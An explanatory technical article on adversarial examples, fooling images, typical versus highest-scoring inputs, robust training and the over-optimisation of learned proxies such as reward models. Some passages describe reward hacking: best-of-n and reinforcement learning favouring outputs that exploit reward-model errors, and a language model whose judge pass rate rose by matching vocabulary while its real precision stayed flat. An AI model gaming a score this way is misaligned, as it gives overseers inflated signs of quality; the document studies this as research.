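# Adversarial Inputs, Typical Class Members and the Over-Optimisation of Learned Proxies

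## Learned scores and the inputs that fool them

A learned proxy is a machine-learning model trained on examples to produce a score that stands in for something harder to measure, called the target. For instance, an image classifier scores a photograph for "cat", and the target is whether the photograph shows a cat. A reward model scores a chatbot's answer, and the target is how much people approve of the answer.

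Proxies like these work well on the inputs they ordinarily receive, so engineers also use them as the quantity that a search procedure tries to maximise. The search may then find an adversarial input, which gets a wrong label or a high score that the target does not justify. Computer scientists have studied such inputs in neural networks since 2013. Researchers who work on language models usually call this problem reward hacking. Over-optimisation means continuing to raise the proxy's score after the target has stopped improving.

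### Where the score comes from

An image enters a classifier as a long list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel. The network multiplies and adds these numbers layer by layer, using weights that training has fixed, and finishes with one number per class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with a network that had learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so every image received a thousand class scores. A final step called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

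$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The probabilities of the thousand classes add up to one for any image, even a picture of nothing. The probability of "cat" can therefore go up just because the scores for other classes went down.

Training adjusts the network's weights until the average loss over the examples is low. The loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. Images of a kind that never appears among the examples don't contribute to the average, so training doesn't directly control their scores.

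A reward model does much the same for text. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Its training data seldom contain absolute marks. Annotators (or another language model) see two responses to one prompt and pick the better, and the usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

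Two responses with equal scores each win half the time, and a response that leads by 2 points wins about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a given prompt would not change the fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

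Value models extend the idea to unfinished work, such as half an answer or a plan, and estimate how well it will turn out. A standard reward model is already close to a value model. It computes a number after every token (a word or piece of a word) of the response, but *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the usual recipe keeps only the last one.

All of these models learn from a finite sample. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model with 72 billion parameters, trained on 82,000 pairs of responses, and calls its score a "proxy metric" for quality. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. Even 26 million pairs cover very little of the space of possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of a hundred tokens, so nearly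 all of the scores a reward model could give are extrapolations.

The extrapolation is often good, but when it is bad, accuracy on held-out comparisons may not reveal it. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench, the standard test, did not consistently come with better results on seven newer tests. When the NVIDIA team trained a language model on prompts unlike those in the reward model's data, misleading scores often made the training unstable or caused it to collapse, so the team restricted the prompts to ones the reward model had already seen.

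### Searching for a high score

Gradient ascent is the most direct kind of search. Training a network involves calculating how the loss would change with a small change in each weight. The same calculus gives the change in a score $s$ with each pixel of the input, while the weights stay frozen. The searcher then moves the input a little way uphill and repeats:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x}$$

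where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and climbed in this way towards a high score for a chosen class, with a penalty to discourage extreme pixel values. They climbed the raw class score $S_c$ and not the softmax probability, precisely because the probability can rise at the expense of the other classes. The method is efficient, but it requires access to the inside of the model.

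Best-of-n sampling requires only the proxy's scores. A generator, such as a language model, produces $n$ candidates, the proxy scores them, and the method returns the one with the highest score. The generator itself doesn't change, so the method can return only what the generator could already produce. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) observes that the chance of finding a rare flaw in the proxy depends on how often the generator produces responses that exploit it and on the number of draws. Suppose one response in a thousand exploits some error and would outscore any response that doesn't. Ten draws will include such a response about 1% of the time, and a thousand draws about 63% of the time. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the method to robots' candidate actions, scored for safety and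 progress on the task, and reports that a larger $n$ increasingly favours candidates whose predicted scores are too optimistic.

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the generator itself. In the NVIDIA system, the language model wrote eight responses to each prompt and the reward model scored them. An update to the weights then made the responses that scored above their group's average more probable and the others less probable. This was repeated for about 800 steps. Gains accumulate from step to step, so behaviour that the original generator almost never produced can become routine. Best-of-n cannot achieve this with any practical number of draws.

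Training against a learned score improves what the score measures and possibly little else. The NVIDIA models gained between 18 and 20 points from this stage of training on ArenaHard, a test of how well answers match human preferences, but lost between 12 and 21 points on a strict test of instruction following. The developers attribute the loss mainly to an overlap between the training prompts and the test prompts, but they add that the reward model encouraged qualities that can conflict with literal constraints.

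### Small changes and unlimited ones

Most research on adversarial inputs has concerned a restricted search. It begins with a real image $x$ that has the correct label $y$, and looks for the small change $\delta$ that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ are the frozen weights, and the condition under "max" forbids changing any pixel value by more than $\varepsilon$. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) makes this maximisation the inner part of a larger problem, which is to choose weights that keep the loss low even under the worst permitted change.

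The classic example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a network now long obsolete, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, kept only its sign, and moved each pixel by 0.007 in that direction, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A single step was enough because tiny changes add up over many pixels. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, later took many smaller steps, clipping the image back into the permitted range after each one, and got finer perturbations that fooled the classifier more often.

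The limit $\varepsilon$ also ensures that the correct label stays the same, because a change that small cannot turn a panda into anything else. If the network labels the new image differently, we know it is wrong without having to look at the image.

Without the limit, the problem becomes $\max_x s(x)$, and $x$ no longer inherits a label from a starting image. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran such searches with an evolutionary algorithm, which mutates images at random and keeps a mutant whenever it beats the current best score for some class. Against a network that read handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced images that scored at least 99.99% for every digit but looked like none of them. A network for photographs was harder to fool. Mutating pixel values independently for 20,000 generations gave a median confidence of only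 21.59% across the thousand classes, although 45 classes reached 99%. Switching to an encoding that favours symmetry and repetition raised the median to 88.11% after 5,000 generations, and people still could not recognise the images. The success of an unlimited search therefore depended heavily on how it represented its candidates, as well as on the proxy.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) places these two problems at opposite ends of a range, and argues that real attackers are seldom limited to small changes. For example, someone trying to stream a pirated boxing match past an automatic filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, since the audience only cares about seeing the fight. Search against a reward model also lies towards the unlimited end, because a chatbot's answer doesn't have to stay within a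 distance $\varepsilon$ of an original answer whose quality people already know.

### How far a search has moved a generator

What a search over a generator does change is how often each output appears. The usual measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. If $p(y)$ is the original probability of output $y$ and $q(y)$ the new one, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

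One takes the new generator's outputs and averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become. The result is zero when the probabilities have not changed.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work through the simplest example, a generator that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a proxy that prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all $n$ draws are 0, so the probability of 0 is $1/2^n$. With two draws, the probabilities of 0 and 1 become 1/4 and 3/4, and the divergence is $\tfrac14\log\tfrac12+\tfrac34\log\tfrac32$, or about 0.13 in natural logarithms. With four draws it is about 0.46. It can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, because a search can at most make a fifty-fifty outcome certain. Making a one-in-a-thousand outcome certain would give $\log 1000$, about 6.9.

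Earlier papers often gave the divergence of best-of-n as exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For a thousand draws, this formula gives 5.9, but the true divergence in this example cannot exceed 0.69. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though a close one when each output is so improbable that draws rarely repeat, as with long texts.

Many training methods subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the generator near its starting point, though the NVIDIA team left this penalty out. But how far the generator moves does not determine how much harm results. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the target plus a constant. It scores every output wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n sampling does no harm, however large n is. Even a small move can cause harm if the proxy's flaw affects outputs close to those the generator already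 produces.

### Queries and repeated observations

"Probing" can mean either querying a model or observing a candidate repeatedly. From here on, a query is one request by a searcher for the proxy's score on a candidate. The searcher uses these scores to decide what to try next. Repeated observation means examining the same candidate more than once, from different angles or with different tests.

Inputs that fool a model are easier to find when the searcher can query it. The textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* describes an attack on commercial image classifiers by people without access to their inner workings. The attackers sent images, collected the labels, trained a substitute network to imitate them, and then ran a gradient search on the substitute. For some services, up to 84% of the resulting images fooled the original classifier. Reinforcement learning also involves a very large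 number of queries. If the batch size of 128 in the NVIDIA settings counts prompts, then eight responses per prompt over 800 steps make roughly 820,000 queries, ten times the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

In repeated observation, the candidate stays the same and only the view changes. Kurakin and colleagues printed their adversarial images, photographed the prints with a phone without carefully controlling the light or angle, and gave the photographs to the classifier. Once printed, the images could no longer be adjusted in response to the classifier's output. Repeated observation can also be combined with search. In their 20,000-generation search against the photograph classifier, Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence over ten crops of each image, so each query contained ten observations and the search tried to increase their average.

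Search can raise a learned score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Wahi describes a system in which an automated judge checked a language model's explanations of its findings. Revising the model's instructions to use the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision at identifying defects did not change. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* warns more generally that a function that is right virtually all of the time on natural inputs may not be safe to guide an enormous search. Yet searches guided by learned scores also produce considerable real improvement, as the NVIDIA results do on most of their benchmarks. The question is when a high score found by search is as reliable as a high score on ordinary inputs.

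## The highest-scoring input and the typical member of a class

A search that maximises a classifier's score for "cat" returns the highest-scoring image it can find, which may be neither a typical cat image nor the most probable one. An input is typical of a class if it lies where most samples from the class fall. For continuous data such as images, the most probable input is the point where the probability density is highest. The highest-scoring input depends on the classifier, and it can lie far from both the typical members and the densest point even when no classifier could be more accurate.

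### Typical samples and the densest point

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times more probable than any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But more than $10^{28}$ sequences have 60 heads, and only one has 100. In practice nobody will see 100 heads, and nearly every run of 100 tosses will contain between 45 and 75 heads.

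The same thing happens with continuous quantities. Take the standard Gaussian (or normal) distribution in $d$ dimensions, written $N(0,I)$, in which each coordinate varies independently with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density at a point $x$ is

$$p(x) = (2\pi)^{-d/2}\, e^{-|x|^2/2}$$

This is highest at the mean, $x=0$, and falls in every direction. The squared distance of a sample from the mean is the sum of $d$ squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so it averages $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. In 100 dimensions, the squared distance is 100, give or take 14, and the distance is 10, give or take 0.7.

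Samples rarely fall near the densest point because there is so little space around it. The volume of a thin shell at radius $r$ grows as $r^{d-1}$, so the probability that a sample falls in the shell is proportional to $r^{d-1}e^{-r^2/2}$, which peaks at $r=\sqrt{d-1}$. In 100 dimensions, the density at the mean is about $5\times10^{21}$ (that is, $e^{50}$) times the density at distance 10, but fewer than one sample in ten trillion falls within a distance of 5 of the mean.

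Information theorists make the idea precise with the typical set, which contains the points whose log-density is close to the average for the distribution. For the standard Gaussian, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, reduce the condition to

$$\tfrac12\,\big|\,d-|x|^2\,\big| \le \epsilon$$

For small $\epsilon$, the typical set is a thin shell at distance $\sqrt d$ from the mean, so it does not contain the mean itself. For example, if a Gaussian distribution over images has a uniformly grey picture as its mean, that picture has the highest density, but samples almost never resemble it.

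A typical sample must lie at the right distance from the mean, but not every point at that distance is typical, as *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) points out. For example, a point whose first coordinate is 10 and whose other 99 are zero lies at the right distance of 10 from the mean, but it is atypical because the largest of a hundred standard normal numbers is usually about 2.5. *StressDream* (2026) therefore describes a typical sample by a collection of statistics that all take values close to their expectations.

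### A correct classifier whose top scores leave the class

Now take two equally common classes in 100 dimensions. Members of class A come from $N(m,I)$ and members of class B from $N(-m,I)$, where $m$ is a vector of length 3. Bayes' rule gives the correct log-odds that an input $x$ belongs to A:

$$\log\frac{P(A\mid x)}{P(B\mid x)} = -\tfrac12|x-m|^2+\tfrac12|x+m|^2 = 2\,m\cdot x$$

When we expand the squares in the classifier's score, we cancel the $|x|^2$ terms, which grow large for inputs far from both classes.

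A member of A has the form $m+z$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian sample. Its score is $2|m|^2+2\,m\cdot z$. The first term is 18, and the second has mean 0 and standard deviation $2|m|=6$, so a typical member scores 18 give or take 6. About one member in 740 scores below zero and gets the wrong label because it looks more like a member of B, and no classifier could do better.

The point $10m$ scores $2\times10\times9=180$. It differs from the mean of A by $9m$, a distance of 27, whereas members of A lie about 10 from the mean. The chance that a member of A lies as far out as $10m$ is less than one in $10^{90}$.

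| Point | Distance from the mean of A | Log-density relative to the mean of A | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical member of A | about 10 | about −50 | 18 ± 6 |
| $m$, the mean of A | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| $10m$ | 27 | −364.5 | 180 |

The score of 180 is correct as a comparison of A with B. The density at $10m$ is extremely low under both classes, but it is $e^{180}$ times lower under B, so A would be the right answer if we knew that the input came from one of the two. The score leaves out the possibility that the input came from neither. It also has no maximum, and $100m$ scores 1,800. The mean of A, the densest point of the class, scores only as much as an average member.

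The score also stays at 18 if we add to $m$ any vector perpendicular to it, however long, even if the result is far from both classes. The classifier ignores 99 of the 100 dimensions. It is right to do so, because they carry no information about which class an input belongs to, although they do help show whether it belongs to either. A classifier can therefore learn to separate its classes perfectly without learning what their members are like.

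How much this matters depends on where a search starts and how far it goes. Moving an average member of A 3 units in the direction of $m$ doubles its score from 18 to 36, but its distance from the mean only rises from 10 to about 10.4, which is well within the normal range. The other 99 coordinates are still those of a real member. A search limited to a million real members would find a top score of about 47, while reaching 180 takes an unrestricted search.

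Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a similar result for ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. An input multiplied by larger and larger factors eventually enters one region and stays there. The gaps between the class scores then grow linearly with the factor, and the softmax confidence in one class tends to 100%. This holds for almost every input, under a very mild condition on the weights.

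The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have an upper limit, and not every classifier behaves this way. A radial basis function network scores inputs by their distance to stored examples, and Hein and colleagues show that it gives all classes nearly equal probability far from the data. For ReLU networks, they proposed adding noise images to the training data and penalising confidence on the nearby input where the network is most confident. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) guarantees that confidence can't become arbitrarily high far from the data by adding an extra class whose score dominates as inputs move away.

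### Fooling images

In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the unrecognisable images they had evolved until networks classified them with near-certain confidence. The networks had learned only the probability of each label given the image. Nguyen and colleagues argued that, in a space with so many dimensions, such a network may assign a class a region far larger than the part that real examples occupy.

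The images fit this account. Many contained the features that distinguish the class and little else, such as the orange of a starfish with the blue of water, or red stitching on a white background for a baseball. The same pattern often appeared many times. Erasing some of the copies slightly lowered the confidence in many of the images. The extra copies had raised the score, much as moving from $m$ towards $10m$ does, although no real object has so many of the same part.

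The search was capable of producing recognisable pictures. Users of Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked, had produced recognisable objects with the same kind of encoding as the team's more successful search. Selection by the network's score usually produced unrecognisable images, though a few resembled their class. Gradient ascent on the confidence also reached 99.99% with mostly unrecognisable images, so the effect did not depend on evolutionary search.

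Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix this by putting the fooling images into a new class, retraining the network and running the search again. For handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds, the search still found new images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. For photographs, one round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network also assigned 45 out of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images to the new class. It had largely learned to detect the style of picture that the encoding produces, which would not help much against a search using a different encoding.

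These networks are long obsolete, but newer ones show the same effect. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. Gradient ascent from random noise raised the score to 0.6, twice that of a typical photograph, but the resulting images still looked like noise. It worked just as well for a caption of random letters. The search method matters here too, since Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got recognisable pictures out of CLIP by optimising at many resolutions at once.

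### The densest images of generative models

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that a generative model would be harder to fool. Such a model also learns how probable each input is, so it could discount a confident label on an improbable image. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which studies networks that do both jobs, writes the combined score as

$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y\mid x) + \log p(x)$$

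An ordinary classifier has only the first term on the right. In the two-class example, the second term rules out $10m$, because the log-density there is about 314 lower than at a typical member. But a search that maximises the combined score for class A ends at $m$, the densest point, and no member of A lies near $m$ either.

In 2014 generative models could not yet handle large photographs, so nobody could test the idea properly. Later models behaved like the Gaussian. Nalisnick and colleagues describe a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles that assigned higher density to pictures of house numbers than to its own training data, though it never generated anything like a house number. Of all the images tested, a model trained on pictures of clothing assigned the highest density to a completely black one, but it never generated a black image.

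Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step, let researchers search directly for the densest images. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024), Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg ran the ordinary process, which is partly random, down to a chosen noise level. They then switched off the randomness and followed the remaining drift to the end, which tends to produce much denser images. In a test on small photographs, they compared the results with 512 ordinary completions of the same half-finished images, and none was denser.

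The images found this way were not good photographs. If the researchers switched off the randomness early, while there was still a lot of noise, they got blank pictures. At intermediate noise levels they got cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons, and at low levels they got blurred photographs. They also found that blurring a real photograph of a face always increased its density, and that more blur increased it more. Across 1,344 images, density had a 97% correlation with how little information an image contained, measured by the size of its compressed file. Six-sevenths of those images were artificially blurred, which probably explains part of the high correlation.

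There are vastly more ways to draw a face with every hair and pore than to draw a smooth one, so each detailed image receives only a tiny share of the probability. A blurred face is like the coin's run of 100 heads. It has a higher probability density than any particular detailed face, but it is almost never sampled.

Very low density is no better. According to *Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025), ordinary samples become more detailed as their density falls, but images of extremely low density are broken. Their method for controlling detail therefore targets a chosen point within the model's normal range of densities, such as the 99th percentile, instead of maximising density.

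Unlike the fooling images, a cartoon or a blurred face is still recognisable to people, even though it isn't typical of its class.

### What robust training changes

Arguments about AI safety raise the question of whether the image that a network scores as most facelike is a face. Fooling images seemed to show that it is not, but results with robustly trained networks reopened the question. Such a network is trained on images that have each been altered by the worst small change, using the two-level optimisation that Mądry and colleagues formulated, so it cannot rely on faint patterns that a tiny change would reverse.

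Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained an otherwise standard classifier in this way and used it to generate images. For each class, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixel values of the real examples and drew a random starting image from it, which was blurry but had roughly the right colours and layout. They then changed the pixels by gradient steps to make the class more probable, keeping the image within a fixed distance of the starting one. The resulting pictures contained recognisable animals and objects, even though the classifier correctly classified only 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes.

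On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored better than those of BigGAN, the leading image generator at the time, on one measure of image quality and much worse on another. The Inception Score is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently and the images cover many classes. The robust classifier's images scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN's and 332 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images inside a neural network, and lower is better. The robust classifier's images scored 36.0 and BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score to their samples being "essentially adversarial examples", which tend to raise the confidence of other networks too. The Inception Score is itself a learned proxy, and the search had in effect raised it. The Fréchet distance is the better guide to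 whether the images are distributed like real ones.

It is easier to see why the search produces objects by looking at a single step. Researchers call a network's gradients perceptually aligned when the changes to the image that would raise a class score make sense to people. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found that the size of the gradient at each pixel correlated with the edges in the image at +0.56 for robust models and −0.45 for ordinary ones. The ordinary models recognised the same objects, but their scores were most sensitive to changes in the flat areas between the edges.

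Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. Real images vary only in certain directions within the space of all pixel values. Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but a classifier needs some sensitivity along the directions in which real images vary to tell them apart. Sensitivity in other directions does not help it do this, so training can remove that sensitivity with little effect on classification. The remaining gradient then points along directions in which real images differ.

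One test of this compared the gradients of classifiers with those of a diffusion model, whose gradients estimate how to make a noisy image more like a real one. Stronger robust training made the two sets of gradients more similar, up to a point. Beyond that point, the similarity declined and accuracy fell steeply, because the classifiers had begun to lose sensitivity to differences that matter.

Srinivas and colleagues also proved that the gradients of the best possible classifier, one that uses the true distribution of every class, show only the parts of an image that help to tell the classes apart. If cats and dogs appear against the same backgrounds, the gradient is zero in the background. Following it could turn a dog into a cat, but would not create a plausible living room around the cat.

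The two-class example has this property in a pure form. The gradient of the score is $2m$ at every point, which is the direction in which the classes differ, so robust training could not improve it. A search that follows this gradient still passes through the class and continues to $10m$. Robust training can correct the direction of a search, but a classifier's score does not show where to stop or supply the details that all classes share. Santurkar and colleagues supplied both from outside the classifier, with their starting images and their limit on distance. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) lets a diffusion model generate the image while a classifier's gradients steer it towards a class, and reports better pictures with a robust classifier than with an ordinary one.

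Without such help, robust classifiers do much worse. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each network, they started from uniform random noise and adjusted it until the network was 90% confident. This is an unusually high score, since robust networks are only 60 to 70% confident about real photographs that they classify correctly. The images were unrecognisable in every class for a network that resisted 43% of attacks. For one that resisted 71%, the horses, dogs and deer were recognisable, but the images for most other classes were still noise.

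They also measured how many dimensions the images found for each class were spread over, using a statistic that equals $k$ when the variation is spread evenly over $k$ directions. The value was about 10 for real photographs of a class, about 250 for images from the most robust networks, and about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for images from an ordinary network. The recognisable horses, dogs and deer came from classes with values of 140 or less. The ordinary network's value is partly a result of the method, because a search that starts from noise and hardly has to move will return images as varied as the noise. But it also shows that almost any noise image is very close to an image that the network confidently labels "cat". With the most robust networks, the search had to move about as far as the distance between two random images.

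## How an input can exploit a score

An input exploits a score if the score is high, the target is absent, and a search that used the proxy found the input. The noise images that networks confidently label "cat" are exploits in this sense. To make the definition exact, choose a threshold $t$ above which a score $s(x)$ counts as high, and let $T(x)$ be 1 if the target is present in the input $x$ and 0 if it is absent. The exploitable region is then

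$$E=\{x : s(x)\ge t \ \text{ and }\ T(x)=0\}$$

and an exploit is a member of $E$ that a search has found. Some targets, such as the quality of an answer, come in degrees. For these, "absent" means far below the quality that ordinary answers with the same score have.

An ordinary error, such as a snapshot of a fox that a classifier labels "cat", also belongs to $E$, but nobody searched for it. It may have the same underlying fault as an error found by search. *Natural Jammers* (2026) describes unmodified test photographs on which robustly trained networks do better than ordinary ones, because the ordinary networks rely on the kind of faint pattern that attacks manipulate. Search makes such errors much more frequent because it selects the inputs with the highest scores.

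An unfamiliar input, meaning one unlike the training data, is not necessarily an exploit. The target may be present, as when a classifier trained on photographs correctly recognises a line drawing of a cat. Or the score may be low, as when the classifier receives noise and gives all its classes similar probabilities.

An input can exploit a score even if the classifier is right about everything it learned. In the example with two Gaussian classes, the score gave the exact odds of A against B, but the search still drifted out of class A. The point it reached is an exploit if the target is "a member of A", but not if the target is "A rather than B". We therefore have to state the target before we can say whether a score has been exploited.

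### Too sensitive or too invariant

A classifier is excessively sensitive if a small change to an input alters the score but not the true class, as when invisible noise added to a picture of a panda makes the classifier label it "gibbon". It is excessively invariant if a change to the input alters the true class but not the score. For example, changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 that some classifiers still label "3". Both faults produce exploits, because the input gets a high score for a class it does not belong to.

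Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that curing excessive sensitivity can make excessive invariance worse. They write $\mathcal O(x)$ for the label that people would give to $x$, and define the size of the smallest change that turns $x$ into a member of another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal O(x+\Delta)\ \text{is a different class}\}$$

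Robust training, the usual defence, protects a network against changes up to some size $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the network learns to ignore a change that alters the class. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller, meaningless changes larger than $\varepsilon$ may still fool it. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a hermit crab. Replacing the crab with a strawberry moves the image a distance of 22 in pixel space, but random noise of the same size is imperceptible. No single $\varepsilon$ treats both changes correctly. A better measure of distance would help. But a measure that always put members of the same class closer together than members of different classes would already solve classification, since we could label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

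They tested this on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image collection on which anyone had trained networks to resist large changes. Their program took a digit, looked for a training image of a different digit, and shifted and rotated that image to match the original as closely as possible. One version changed as few pixels as it could, typically about 25 of the 784. Another could change every pixel, but only by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the same limits.

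Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. By this standard, the program changed the class of 55 of 100 images when it altered few pixels, 21 of 100 with the limit of 0.3, and 37 of 100 with the limit of 0.4. The handmade alterations succeeded in 26% of cases at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

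The table shows how often several classifiers agreed with people about the images whose class had changed. All the classifiers were 99% accurate on unmodified digits.

| Classifier | Few pixels changed | All pixels, up to 0.3 | All pixels, up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained against changes of limited Euclidean length | 27% | 5% | 19% |
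| Binary-ABS, a different kind of defence | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The middle column is based on a few dozen images at most, but every defended classifier did worse than the undefended one in all three columns. When the researchers trained a series of networks against increasingly large changes, agreement with people fell as $\varepsilon$ rose.

They also tested a network whose developers had proved that at least 87% of test digits would keep their correct label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 images at that limit, the network gave the original label for 96% but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade images, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's label will not change, and the correct label had changed for many of these images.

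Such a network can still be very accurate on ordinary test digits because these are all centred and straightened, so few of them are close to a digit of another class. When the defended networks were also trained on rotated and shifted digits, they agreed with people more often, but still less often than the undefended network did. It is less clear whether robust networks for photographs have the same fault, since few of them resist changes large enough to alter what a photograph shows.

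### Why rare errors lie close by

Excessive sensitivity is more of a problem because the errors usually lie close to real images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is so even when errors are rare.

Take an image that a classifier labels correctly, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of its $n$ pixel values. Suppose the classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of these noisy images wrong, and suppose also that the errors fill a half-space, which means everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Let $d$ be the distance from the clean image to that boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and this part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. An error occurs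 when it exceeds $d$, so

$$P(Z>d/\sigma)=\mu \quad\text{and therefore}\quad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal number and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. If 1% of the noisy images are errors, the nearest error is $2.33\sigma$ away.

The noise is typically much longer than the distance to the nearest error. Its typical length is $\sigma\sqrt n$, as for any Gaussian sample in many dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical draw of noise is about $388\sigma$ long, 167 times the distance to the nearest error. Random noise spreads its length over all these dimensions, whereas a gradient search can move straight towards the boundary. Making errors rarer helps little. If one noisy image in a million were an error, the nearest error would still be only $4.75\sigma$ away.

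The boundary of a real neural network isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula against several networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and then used a gradient search to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance they found was close to the prediction. In one example, noise with $\sigma=0.08$ made a network label a picture of a panda "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of draws. The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. Both distances are far smaller than the length of a typical draw of the noise, which was about 31.

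The half-space assumption matters when we measure from the clean image, because without it a 1% error rate does not determine how far away the nearest error is. For instance, if the errors were all the points more than $389.6\sigma$ from the clean image, noise would still land on an error about 1% of the time. Errors could also lie much closer than $2.33\sigma$, in a pocket so small that noise almost never lands in it.

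The assumption is unnecessary if we measure from the noisy images instead. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, if 1% of the noisy images are errors, at least half of the noisy images lie within $2.33\sigma$ of an error, whatever shape the set of errors has. Even in the example with distant errors, a typical noisy image is only about $1.6\sigma$ from one. A classifier that misclassifies an appreciable fraction of noisy images can therefore be fooled by small changes to most noisy images, but not necessarily by small changes to clean ones. For example, Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network for MNIST digits resisted small changes better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise.

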